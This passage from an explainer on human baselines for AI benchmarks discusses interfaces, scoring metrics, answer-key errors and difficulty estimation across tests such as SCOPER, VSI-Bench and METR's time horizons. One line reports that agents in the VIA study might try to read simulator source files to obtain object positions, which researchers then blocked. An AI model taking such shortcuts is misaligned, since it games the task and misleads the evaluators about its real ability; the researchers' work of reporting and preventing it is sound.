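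The agent did much worse when it had to find the view itself, even though it had depth measurements and kept a map, both of which people lacked. It took 24 steps on average, compared with 9 for people. The human-model gap was 0.50 points with the still image and 1.94 points with movement, so about three-quarters of the larger gap came from having to find a good view. Scoring people only on the movement version would not have shown this. The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how many people took part, and the agent dates from early 2025.

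The paper also describes the agent as reaching 60.7% of human accuracy, which is 3.00 divided by 4.94. But the lowest possible grade is 1, so an agent that got everything wrong would reach 20% on this measure. Measured from that minimum, the agent scored 2.00 points and people scored 3.94, so the agent reached about 51% of the human score.

### SCOPER: the same commands for people and models

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough procedure than any of these earlier tests. It has 870 simulated household tasks, such as finding and washing any dirty dishes in the kitchen. The player, either a person or a model, chooses one command at a time, such as going to the sink, opening a cupboard or picking up a bowl. A separate program carries out the movement, so nobody fails for lack of steering skill. The program sends back images but never reports whether the action worked.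 On some tasks it introduces failures, such as an object slipping from the gripper, which the player has to notice in the images.

The tasks come in two modes. In the assisted mode, the player names a type of object, such as "drawer", and the program picks the one the task needs. In the grounded mode, the player has to find the object and point to it in an image, but may use three times as many commands.

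Before testing anyone, Wei and colleagues had an automatic "teacher" attempt every task in both modes. The teacher knew the goal and could read the simulator's hidden state. The researchers kept only the tasks it completed, including those with deliberate failures. This shows that the commands are sufficient for every remaining task. It doesn't show that the images provide enough information, because the teacher didn't depend on them, so evidence for that has to come from the human results.

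Ten people who had not helped design the tasks took part. They had the same images, tool descriptions and command limits as the models, and pointed by clicking. Two different people did each task, one in each mode, so nobody could benefit from having seen a task before. Wei and colleagues also spread the task types evenly, giving each participant about a fifth of the tasks of every type. The 1,740 attempts averaged 174 per person, which would take almost nine hours at three minutes per attempt.

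| | Assisted mode | Grounded mode |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1% | 36.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 27.7% | 23.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Embodied-R1.5, a model built for robots | 8.2% | 3.3% |

Having to find and point at objects made no visible difference to people, whose scores in the two modes differ by only two tasks. Every model did worse in the grounded mode, even though it allowed more commands. GPT-6 Astra lost 5.5 points overall and 8.9 points on tasks where the scene contained several objects of the type it needed. In the assisted mode, the program chose the right object for it. GPT-6 Astra trails people by 53 points in the assisted mode and 59 in the grounded mode. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pointing, because the command limit also changed between modes.

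Wei and colleagues checked the 78 human failures for tasks with an ambiguous instruction or a success condition that did not match the instruction. They found none, so they did not change or remove any tasks. The low number of failures supports their finding. People failed 40 tasks in one mode and 38 in the other, so at least 832 of the 870 tasks were solved by at least one person.

This kind of review can miss some faults, such as a success condition that is too lenient. A person who leaves a dish dirty may then pass, and nobody will look at the attempt again. Developers can catch such errors by also checking a random sample of successful attempts.

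In 63 of the 78 human failures, the person ran out of commands, and in the other 15 they stopped before the task was complete. If all 63 had succeeded with more commands, the human score would have been 99.1%. The same generous assumption would raise GPT-6 Astra's score in the assisted mode to about 83%, but the real improvement would probably be much smaller. In about a third of its failed attempts, the model issued the same command at least three times in a row, which suggests that it was often stuck rather than short of commands.

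### Remote operators of physical robots

On a physical robot, the nearest equivalent is a person who controls the machine remotely. In *Teleopit* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and the robot copies their body, hand and head movements. The operator sees through the robot's camera, with delays of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 seconds in different parts of the system. The test task was to move a bottle from a table into a box next to it.

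| Who controlled the robot | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | 96 of 100 | 96% |
| ACT, a learned control policy | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| GR00T N1.7, a learned control policy | 19 of 20 | 95% |

The operator's result shows that the robot can do the task. Its hands can hold the bottle, and its camera view and balance are good enough. If a policy had succeeded only twice in 20 attempts, the developers could have ruled out the hardware as the main cause of its failures.

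People would almost never fail to place a bottle with their own hands, so most of the operator's four failures probably came from the remote control or the robot. The 96% success rate therefore doesn't measure how well people place bottles. It also doesn't show how well a typical operator would do, because Wu and colleagues do not report how many operators took part or how experienced they were.

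As with other human scores, a policy could exceed the 96%. It does not have to interpret a delayed video image while wearing a headset, and it might learn to do better than the person who trained it. The results cannot show whether either policy did, because a success rate of 95% over 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

The policies also depended on the operator. Both learned from recordings of the operator's 96 successful attempts, and both used the same software to keep the robot balanced and turn intended movements into motor commands. Their high scores show that they could reproduce a task a person had demonstrated on the same equipment, not that a robot can match people at handling objects in general.

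### How the interface changes a model's score

The controls affect models as well as people. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose AI agents a visual interface for controlling a robot arm. The agent moves a virtual gripper in a picture of the scene, checks its position, and adjusts it as often as necessary before telling the real arm to move there. A person positions an object in 3D design software in much the same way.

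Hu and colleagues also tested the agents without this interface. The agents received the same images and used the same arm controller, but every command took effect immediately, with no preview. Since everything else stayed the same, comparing the two conditions measures what the interface contributes.

The choice of model still matters a great deal when the interface is fixed. On six simulated tabletop tasks, with ten starting arrangements each, OpenAI's Codex agent succeeded 38% of the time with the model Terra 5.6, 73% with Sol 5.6 and 100% with Astra 6. Also giving the agents a written list of example gripper positions made a smaller difference, raising success from 68% to 74% for Codex and from 62% to 76% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

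In SCOPER, Wei and colleagues told models whether their last action had worked, which raised success rates by 6.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and by up to 12.4 points for other models. They also built a harness that keeps notes on what the model has seen, checks the effect of each action and limits repeated commands. In the assisted mode, it raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, from 18.5% to 37.3%, narrowing its gap with people from 77 points to 58. GPT-6 Astra gained only 4.8 points from the same harness, so weaker models may benefit more from harnesses like this.

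An interface can also give a model information that people do not have. Hu and colleagues found that agents might try to read the simulator's source files to get the exact positions of objects, so they blocked access to files. When participants see only the screen, developers need to check that the model is also working from the images.

Hu and colleagues based their interface on an earlier one for human operators, so researchers could test people on much the same screen. Such a test would show whether a preview helps people as much as it helps models.

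### Measuring what the interface costs people

Developers can estimate how much the interface affects people by letting them practise, testing them under the agent's restrictions, and then testing some of them without those restrictions.

Participants should practice in scenes that are not part of the test, so that they learn the controls but not the layout of the test scenes. Knowing the building can make a large difference, at least to models. The original Room-to-Room model succeeded 38.6% of the time in buildings from its training data and 21.8% in new ones. Developers can stop the practice when scores level off. For example, if participants complete 50%, 70%, 82% and 83% of the tasks in four successive rounds, further practice is unlikely to help much. The report should state how long participants practiced, as it should for experts' preparation.

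In the main test, people get the same camera view, commands, feedback and limits on steps or errors as the agent. For each failure, the developers record whether the person ran out of steps, stopped too early, gave an invalid command or did the wrong thing. They can use this record to decide which restriction to examine next. On SCOPER it would be the command limit, and on ALFRED it might be the rule about failed actions.

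Finally, the developers lift that restriction for some attempts. In *EMemBench* (2026), a test of how well agents remember past episodes, people answered the same questions first from memory and then with the full record of the episode open. Their accuracy rose from 23.2% to 65.6%. Answering the same questions twice may have helped a little, but most of the 42-point gain probably came from lifting the restriction. A human baseline of 23.2% would therefore have been a poor measure of whether people could work out the answers.

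A better design avoids repeating tasks. Suppose 20 people and 40 tasks are available. Half the people do tasks 1 to 20 with the agent's restrictions and tasks 21 to 40 without them, and the other half do the reverse. Half of each group starts with the unrestricted tasks, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Every task then gets ten attempts under each condition, and nobody sees a task twice. If possible, the model should take both versions too. The results might look like this:

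| | With the agent's restrictions | Without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 94% | 16 points |
| Model | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| Human-model gap | 17 points | 24 points | |

The restrictions lowered people's score by 16 points and the model's by 9, so the gap is smaller than it is with easier controls. Each gap is valid for its own conditions, but subtracting the model's 61% under the restrictions from people's 94% with easier controls would give a misleading gap of 33 points.

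If there isn't enough money to repeat every task, the developers can repeat a random sample without the restriction. They should not choose only the tasks that people failed, because some of those failures were bad luck. People would do better on those tasks the second time even with the same controls, so the developers would overestimate how much the interface lowers scores.

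## Scoring people and models with the same metric

Even when people and models take the same test under the same conditions, the metric can favour one of them, because every scoring rule rewards some abilities more than others. Suppose a question about a living room asks how far the lamp is from the door, and the true distance is 4 metres. Someone who answers 5 metres has a good sense of the room but gets no credit under a rule that accepts only the exact number.

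### Distances and room sizes in VSI-Bench

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding with more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Four of its eight tasks are multiple choice, and the other four require a numerical answer, such as the number of chairs in a room or the room's area in square metres. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced mean relative accuracy to score these numerical answers, giving partial credit for near misses.

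The metric first divides the size of the error by the true value. It then compares this relative error with ten limits: 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 50%. The score is the share of limits that the error stays below:

mean relative accuracy = (number of limits t for which |guess − truth| ÷ truth < t) ÷ 10.

A guess of 5 metres for a true distance of 4 metres has a relative error of 25%. That is below the limits of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, but not below the 25% limit, so the guess scores 0.5. A guess of 4.2 metres scores 0.9, and a guess of 6 metres scores 0.

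The metric penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. If the true distance is 4 metres, a guess of 6 metres is 1.5 times too high and scores 0, while a guess of 2.67 metres is 1.5 times too low and scores 0.4. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, points out that the metric is also stricter about short distances. An error of 30 centimetres reduces the score to 0.4 when the true distance is 1 metre, but does not reduce it when the true distance is 10 metres.

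For the human baseline on VSI-Bench, people answered 400 of the benchmark's questions, 50 from each task, with unlimited time, and could replay the videos as often as they wanted. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) list the human scores beside those of GPT-5, the best model they tested on the benchmark.

| Task | Metric | People | GPT-5 | Human-model gap |
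|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | Mean relative accuracy | 94.3 | 53.3 | 41.0 |
| Absolute distance | Mean relative accuracy | 47.0 | 34.5 | 12.5 |
| Object size | Mean relative accuracy | 60.4 | 73.3 | −12.9 |
| Room size | Mean relative accuracy | 45.9 | 47.5 | −1.6 |
| Relative distance | Accuracy | 94.7 | 63.7 | 31.0 |
| Relative direction | Accuracy | 95.8 | 48.7 | 47.1 |
| Route plan | Accuracy | 95.8 | 50.3 | 45.5 |
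| Order of appearance | Accuracy | 100.0 | 68.9 | 31.1 |
| Average | | 79.2 | 55.0 | 24.2 |

People averaged 79.2, scoring 94 or more on five tasks and between 46 and 60 on the three that ask for a measurement. Answers on absolute distance get partial credit, and someone who missed every distance by 28% would score 50. People's score of 47.0 on that task therefore doesn't mean that they got half the distances wrong.

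The average gap of 24 points comes from the five tasks that don't involve measurement, where people averaged 96.1 and GPT-5 averaged 57.0, a gap of 39 points. On the three measurement tasks, people and GPT-5 averaged almost the same, at 51.1 and 51.8.

The average can even change whether people or models appear to be ahead. A new model that scored 90 on each measurement task and 75 on each of the others would average 80.6, just above the human average. Someone might announce that it had reached human-level spatial understanding, although it would still trail people by about 21 points on counting, relative position, routes and order.

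The newest models already estimate some sizes better than people. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports relative errors on VSI-Bench questions instead of scores. The score, mean relative accuracy, is always at least 100% minus twice the average relative error. OpenAI's Astra had an average error of 9% on object size, so it must have scored at least 82, compared with 60.4 for people. Its error of 24% on room size implies at least 52, compared with 45.9. On absolute distance, its error of 28% implies at least 44, so it may or may not have beaten the human score of 47.0. These errors cover only the answers that contained a valid number, and the questions may differ from the 400 that people answered.

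Developers who use numerical questions should therefore publish the score for each task and check how much the result depends on how close an answer has to be. *ROAM-Bench* (2026) includes such a check. Two people each estimated 20 distances, 20 room areas and 20 gap widths, and the developers scored their answers and the models' answers with the full tolerance, three-quarters of it and half of it. If the order of people and models changes between the three versions, the ranking depends on the choice of tolerance.

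### Distance thresholds in FlowBench

Multiple-choice questions can also depend on precise measurement. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the player a picture with text saying that an object will move, for instance 10 centimetres to the left. The player then answers a question about the scene after the move. Some questions are about relations, such as which of two objects will be closer to a third. Others involve a threshold, such as whether two objects will be within a given number of centimetres of each other.

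Twelve volunteers from the researchers' laboratory gave 403 answers about photographs of robots' work surfaces and 120 about simulated rooms. The table compares the volunteers with GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning setting.

| Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra | Human-model gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes, all questions | 77.2% | 88.4% | −11.2 |
| Real scenes, relations | 87.2% | 94.2% | −7.0 |
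| Real scenes, distance thresholds | 71.3% | 85.6% | −14.3 |
| Simulated scenes, all questions | 64.2% | 54.6% | 9.6 |

On real scenes, the model's lead was twice as large on threshold questions as on questions about relations. A threshold can turn a small misjudgement into a wrong answer. Suppose two objects will be 14 centimetres apart and the question asks whether they will be within 15. Someone who estimates 16 centimetres answers no and gets no credit. Under mean relative accuracy, the same estimate would score 0.8. Two participants said that judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural.

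People also trailed on relations, so the metric explains only part of the result. They often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right 84% of the time when the move left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5% when it changed the answer.

In simulated scenes, Astra scored 60.2% at its highest reasoning setting, 4 points below people, a gap smaller than the human score's margin of error of about 8 points. Threshold questions did not always favour the model in these scenes. Astra did better than people at judging whether one object would be near another (60.0% against 46.7%), but much worse at counting how many would be near (19.0% against 50.0%). Each of these two human scores comes from only about 15 answers.

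Liu and colleagues call their comparisons indicative because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. The result on real scenes is still strong evidence that Astra outperforms this group of people on this kind of question. It is weaker evidence about spatial ability in general, because Astra's lead would have been smaller on a test with fewer thresholds.

### Path length and exploration

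On navigation tasks, the most common metric after plain success is success weighted by path length, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*. For N attempts, it is

(1 ÷ N) × the sum of S × L ÷ max(P, L),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest possible route, and P is the length of the route taken. Someone who reaches a goal 10 metres away by the shortest route scores 1. Someone who first looks into two other rooms and walks 25 metres scores 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4.

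Weighting success by path length lowers the scores of people who explore, even when exploring is sensible. The shortest route is calculated from a complete map, which a person in an unfamiliar building doesn't have. Suppose people find the goal in 95 of 100 attempts and travel 1.6 times the shortest distance each time, while a model succeeds in 70 attempts and travels 1.1 times the shortest distance. People score 95 ÷ 1.6, or 59%, and the model scores 70 ÷ 1.1, or 64%, even though it fails six times as often.

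A metric that penalizes longer routes makes sense for a delivery robot, because detours waste time and battery power. It is less suitable for comparing how well people and models understand a building. People may also take a longer route because nobody told them that distance counted, so the instructions should explain the scoring rule.

The size of the effect depends on the task. On ALFRED, where the instructions describe each step, a similar penalty lowered the human score only from 91% to 85.8%. Developers can report the success rate and the path length separately, and compare path lengths only on tasks that both the person and the model completed. They can also compare a model's route with a person's instead of the shortest one, as ARC-AGI-3 does with the number of actions.

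### Human-normalised scores on Atari games

Video games have no common scale, because a good score may be 30 points in one game and 17,000 in another. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) compared their model, DQN, with a person on 49 Atari games by using a human-normalised score:

100 × (model's score − random player's score) ÷ (human score − random player's score).

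A model that plays no better than random button presses gets 0%, and one that matches the human score gets 100%. The human scores came from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes. The tester used the same emulator as the model, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload.

The formula becomes unstable when the person barely beats random play. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684. DQN scored about 2.5 times as many points as the tester, but its human-normalised score was 2,539% because the tester was only 1,041 points above random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration, the tester scored 4,367 and DQN scored 0. DQN's average over the two games is about 1,270%, which hides its complete failure in the second.

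*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner et al., 2020) criticised the mean and the median, the usual ways to summarise these scores. A few games like Video Pinball dominate the mean, and the median would stay the same even if a model scored zero on almost half the games. The paper recommended capping the score for each game before averaging.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected to the human baseline itself. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, they compared algorithms with human world records and found that the best algorithms of the time were still far behind on most games. Their criticism is fair if "superhuman" means better than any person. But a world record is a dedicated player's best result, often after years of practice, so it is no better than the tester's score for estimating how a typical person plays.

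If several people played each game, researchers could instead report the percentage of players that a model outperforms, a measure that Burnell and colleagues propose. This would also avoid the unstable division.

### Correcting for guessing

To remove the effect of lucky guesses from a multiple-choice score, researchers usually calculate

corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level).

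Correcting scores for chance sets random guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 1. This removes most of the difference that Kang and colleagues found between two-option questions, where chance is 50%, and the same questions with their original options, where chance is about 25%.

| Viewing condition | Two options | Original options | Two options, corrected | Original options, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
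| Glimpse | 59.2% | 41.1% | 18% | 21% |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3% | 41.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Free viewing | 67.2% | 51.0% | 34% | 35% |
| Guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% | 47% | 44% |

In guided search, for example, the two scores become (73.6 − 50) ÷ 50, or 47%, and (57.8 − 25) ÷ 75, or 44%. The corrected scores are within 4 points of each other in all four conditions, so most of the drop in accuracy came from fewer lucky guesses.

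The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among all the options. But people often rule out one or two options and guess among the rest, so the corrected score is not exactly the share of questions they could answer. The correction also changes the size of every gap. With two options, scores of 90% and 80% become 80% and 60%, so the gap doubles. When people and a model take the same items, the correction cannot change which of them is ahead.

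Correcting for chance is most useful for judging how far a low score is above guessing. On relative direction in VSI-Bench, GPT-5 scored 48.7%, about half the human score of 95.8%. Chance level is 33.9%, so the corrected scores are 22% for GPT-5 and 94% for people, which puts GPT-5 at less than a quarter of the human score.

Numerical questions have no fixed chance level, but a model can still score highly by guessing a common answer. One model in Yang and colleagues' study scored 47.5 on object counting without seeing the videos, partly because it often answered 2. People scored slightly less than that on absolute distance, even after watching the video as often as they liked. For numerical tasks, developers should therefore also report the score from always giving the most common answer.

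### Free-text answers and judge models

Free-text questions avoid guessing among options, but they require a way to decide whether each answer is right. Automatic matching can be too strict. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) re-examined answers that the official scoring rules had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, a test about text in images, a judge model accepted between 28% and 48% of each model's rejected answers, which raised the scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On a set of chart questions, it accepted at most 4%.

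Strict matching could lower people's scores even more than models' scores, because people have not learned the answer key's format. Someone who types "half past five" may get no credit if the key says "5:30". This is one reason CityEQA and OpenEQA use a language model to grade answers.

When a model judges responses, its scores need to be checked against those of human graders. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people and models notice when a question about a room has no answer, such as one about what is inside a closed box. GPT-4o judged the responses, and on a random sample of 300, its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the human graders' scores, where 1 would be perfect.

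A high correlation does not show that a judge is equally strict with people and models. If human graders give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, although the judge always scores a point too low. A judge could also be harsher on short answers, which would lower people's scores more than models' if people write less. A participant may type "grey", while a model writes that the car beside the red one is grey and parked at the kerb. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that judges could prefer answers padded with repetition, though GPT-4 did so much less often than two weaker models. The study used open-ended questions without a fixed answer, so the effect is probably smaller when the judge can compare a short answer with a key.

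Wu and colleagues report that people recognised 91.2% of the unanswerable questions and the best model, from 2025, recognised 42.8%. A judge would have to be extremely unfair to create a gap that large, but smaller gaps are much easier to distort. Suppose people answer 90% of questions correctly and a model 80%. If the judge accepts 86% of the people's correct answers and 96% of the model's, and rejects every wrong one, people score 77.4% and the model 76.8%, so the people's lead shrinks from 10 points to 0.6.

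Developers can test for this with, say, 100 human answers and 100 model answers. Two people grade the answers without knowing which came from a model, and the developers use those grades to compare the judge's mistakes on each set. If the judge rejects correct human answers more often than correct model answers, the developers can rewrite its instructions or ask people and models for answers of similar length, and repeat the check.

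### Wrong and disputed answer keys

Even with a fair judge, errors in the answer key make scores wrong, and they can favor models over people because a model may have learned from data with the same mistakes. *ReVSI* found errors in VSI-Bench's key, which comes from 3D scans with imperfect labels. Many models specially trained for spatial tasks learned from data made the same way. On VSI-Bench, these models appeared to gain a lot from their training, but *ReVSI* did not find the same large and consistent gains with its corrected questions.

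Errors in an answer key can hide a gap between people and models. For example, a test might have 100 questions, 10 of them with wrong answers in the key. On the 90 sound questions, people get 95% right and a model gets 85% right, which gives them 85.5 and 76.5 points. On the other 10, people give the true answer and get nothing, but the model has learned the errors and matches the key on eight. The final scores are 85.5 and 84.5, a gap of 1 point, even though people are 10 percentage points ahead on the sound questions.

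Some test items have no clearly right answer. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 text embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. On a dataset that assigns an emotion to each message, people scored 45.8%. One message, "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", does not fit any single emotion well. Agreement between two annotators was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they sorted scientific papers into topics, their agreement was no better than chance. They scored 49.2% on that task, and the best model scored 84.6%.

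El Assadi and colleagues conclude that such "superhuman" scores probably show that models reproduce patterns in the labels, not that they understand emotions or topics better than people do. That is plausible, but their data do not prove it. Each task had only 20 to 50 items and one or two annotators, all of whom also co-wrote the paper. Models also beat people at ranking texts by relevance, scoring 96.4% against 87.2%, even though the annotators agreed well on that task. Low agreement is a good reason to inspect a dataset, but not enough to dismiss a model's lead.

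Ying, Collins and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine text benchmarks for *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, published in August 2026. The benchmarks covered subjects such as irony, social situations and moral judgement. The 117 participants, recruited through Prolific, rated every answer option from 0 to 100, which gave about ten ratings per item.

On average, participants agreed with the answer keys 69.7% of the time. Agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on a test of whether a remark is supportive, where chance is 50%. The answer key lists the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

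Careless answers and honest differences of opinion also lower agreement, so the 69.7% does not mean that 30% of the keys are wrong. The researchers also chose benchmarks on subjective topics, so the figure is weak evidence about questions such as how many chairs are in a room. But on the supportiveness test, where people scored below chance, the key is more likely to be at fault than people's ability to recognise support, because what counts as supportive depends on how people understand a remark.

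An answer key based on a majority vote can make a model look superhuman even when every label is reasonable. If 60% of people call a remark ironic and 40% do not, the answer key is "ironic" and people score 60% on average. A model that always predicts the majority view scores 100%. Predicting the most common opinion is a skill, but the model's higher score does not show that the other 40% misunderstood the remark. For such questions, *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recommends comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's.

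When a question does have a right answer, developers can correct the answer key and rescore everyone. Reviewers should not know which answers came from people and which from models, and they should also check some questions that people got right. Liu and colleagues rechecked every real-scene FlowBench question that both participants had missed and found no wrong labels, so errors in the key are unlikely to have caused the low human score.

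## Using human results to judge how hard a task is

If the answer key is sound, developers can judge how hard each item is from people's results on that item, but not from their average score across all items. An average of 70% on 100 items could mean that each item is moderately hard, or that everyone solved the same 70 items and nobody solved the other 30, which would suggest that those 30 are faulty.

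Human data can provide four measures of difficulty.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who succeed | How many people in the group get the item right | How much work a correct answer takes |
| Time taken | How much work a correct answer takes | People who fail or give up |
| Viewing time needed | How quickly people recognise what an image shows | Searching and reasoning |
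| Difficulty rating | How hard someone thinks the item is | Whether people actually fail it |

The share of people who get a task right and the time they take can rank tasks differently. Nearly everyone can add up 40 prices, but it takes several minutes. A trick question may take five seconds to answer, and most people may get it wrong.

The share of people who solve an item is the easiest measure of difficulty to collect, because it comes from the same answers as the human baseline, but it is imprecise for small groups. If 7 of 10 people solve an item, the true share could be from about 40% to 90%. If 70 of 100 do, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. The share also depends on the test conditions, such as how long people see an image.

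### What "at least two of ten" lets through

A solvability filter keeps an item only if enough people solve it. ARC-AGI-2 required two people, and ARC-AGI-3 has a similar rule. Suppose ten people try each item and a share p of the population can solve it. The item passes unless nobody in the group solves it or exactly one person does, so the probability of passing is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10 × p × (1 − p)⁹.

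For an item that 10% of people can solve, this is 1 − 0.349 − 0.387, or about 26%.

| Share of people who can solve the item | Chance of passing | Average share of the ten who solved it, if it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 21% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |

The filter removes items that nobody can solve, provided people cannot guess the answer. It keeps most items that only one person in five can solve, but rejects 74% of those that only one in ten can solve, so a rejected item is not necessarily impossible.

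An item that 10% of people can solve passes only when the group happens to do unusually well on it, so the recorded share for such items when they pass averages 23% (last column). Developers who use the same answers to filter the items and to calculate the human baseline will therefore set the baseline too high. They can avoid this by testing new people on the items they kept.

On multiple-choice items, the rule is much too lenient. If everyone guesses among four options, an item passes 76% of the time. Requiring six correct answers out of ten reduces this to 2%, but also rejects about 31% of items whose answer half the population knows.

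### Item response theory

Comparing shares is misleading when different people answer different items. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's abilities and the items' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Someone one unit above it has a 73% chance, and someone one unit below it has a 27% chance.

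Suppose a strong group with an ability of 1 answers item A, and a weak group with an ability of −1 answers item B. The developers know these abilities from other items that both groups answered. Each group gets its item right 60% of the time, which means its ability exceeds the item's difficulty by 0.41. Item A therefore has a difficulty of 0.59 and item B a difficulty of −1.41, although the equal success rates make them look equally hard. An average person, with an ability of 0, would solve item A 36% of the time and item B 80% of the time.

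*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks, including vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation. Each child got items chosen to suit them, so mostly older children saw the fraction items, and the raw share correct would have made fractions look too easy. The researchers instead estimated difficulty with item response models that also allowed for lucky guesses.

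A common extension gives each item a second number, its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak respondents. An item that strong respondents fail as often as weak ones may well have a wrong answer key. *AUDITA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about audio, fits this version to the answers of people and models together. But putting people and models on one scale assumes that the same items are hard for both, which benchmark developers need to check.

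The method needs far more participants than most human baselines have. When abilities are known, the standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n people answer the item and a share p get it right. For an item that half of them solve, the margin of error is about 1.2 units with 10 people, 0.4 with 100 and 0.2 with 300. With 10 people each, even the 2-unit difference between items A and B would be barely detectable. Easy items need even more people. An item that 90% of people solve needs about 280 people to reach the precision that 100 give for an item that half solve. Ten people will all solve the easier item 35% of the time, and that result would show only that the item is easy.

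Few benchmark developers can recruit that many people, so some use models as the respondents. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulty from 12 models, then repeated the calculation without each model in turn. Each new set of estimates had a correlation above 0.90 with the original set. This is limited evidence that the estimates are precise, because each new set used 11 of the same 12 models and would be similar to the original even if both were imprecise. The estimates also measure difficulty for models, which may differ from difficulty for people.

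### The answers of 900,000 Japanese students

School examinations can supply enough people. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the 2022 exams of Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability, which tests ninth-grade students nationwide. It has 44 questions, many with diagrams. The published results cover 928,509 students, so sampling error in the average scores is negligible. On average, students correctly answered 49.7% of the questions in science, 52.0% in mathematics and 69.3% in Japanese language.

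The results also show how students went wrong. On one question, students had to explain why two even numbers that differ by 4 add up to a multiple of 4. About 20% gave the standard explanation in full, and another 20% left the question blank. A success rate alone would not distinguish students who gave up from those who misunderstood.

Takami and colleagues compared the students with 11 models. The table shows the results for two of these models on the questions that required a written answer. Two of the researchers marked those answers.

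| Subject | Written questions | Students | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 57.7% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Mathematics | 10 | 53.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Japanese | 4 | 71.2% | 37.5% | 25.0% |

Japanese was the easiest subject for students and the hardest for both models. For example, all the models failed to write dictated kanji characters. The student figures are extremely precise because they come from hundreds of thousands of participants, but four questions are too few to establish a general pattern, since each one is worth 25 points.

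The published data are also not enough to fit an item response model, because they show how many students solved each question but not whether the students who solved one question also solved another. Takami and colleagues note that researchers can apply to the education ministry for more detailed data.

### How long skilled people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judges how hard a task is by how long people take to finish it, because success rates help little with tasks that any qualified person can finish eventually. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, from picking out a script file in a few seconds to programming jobs that take many hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks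 that had no human attempts.

They then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human completion time, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This has the same form as the Rasch model, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter, or roughly 20 to 30 minutes for o3. METR (2026) cautions that the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% figure, because both come from the same two-parameter curve.

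The time humans took on a task predicted model failure well, explaining about 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate (R² = 0.83, or about 0.80 in the paper's text). Later discussion has mostly disputed how far this holds for tasks of similar length. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, chelsea, calculated R² separately for the test's three collections of tasks and got 0.27 for the shortest tasks, 0.48 for the main collection of longer ones, and 0.01 for the third. The last figure means little because that collection has only seven tasks, all about eight hours long.

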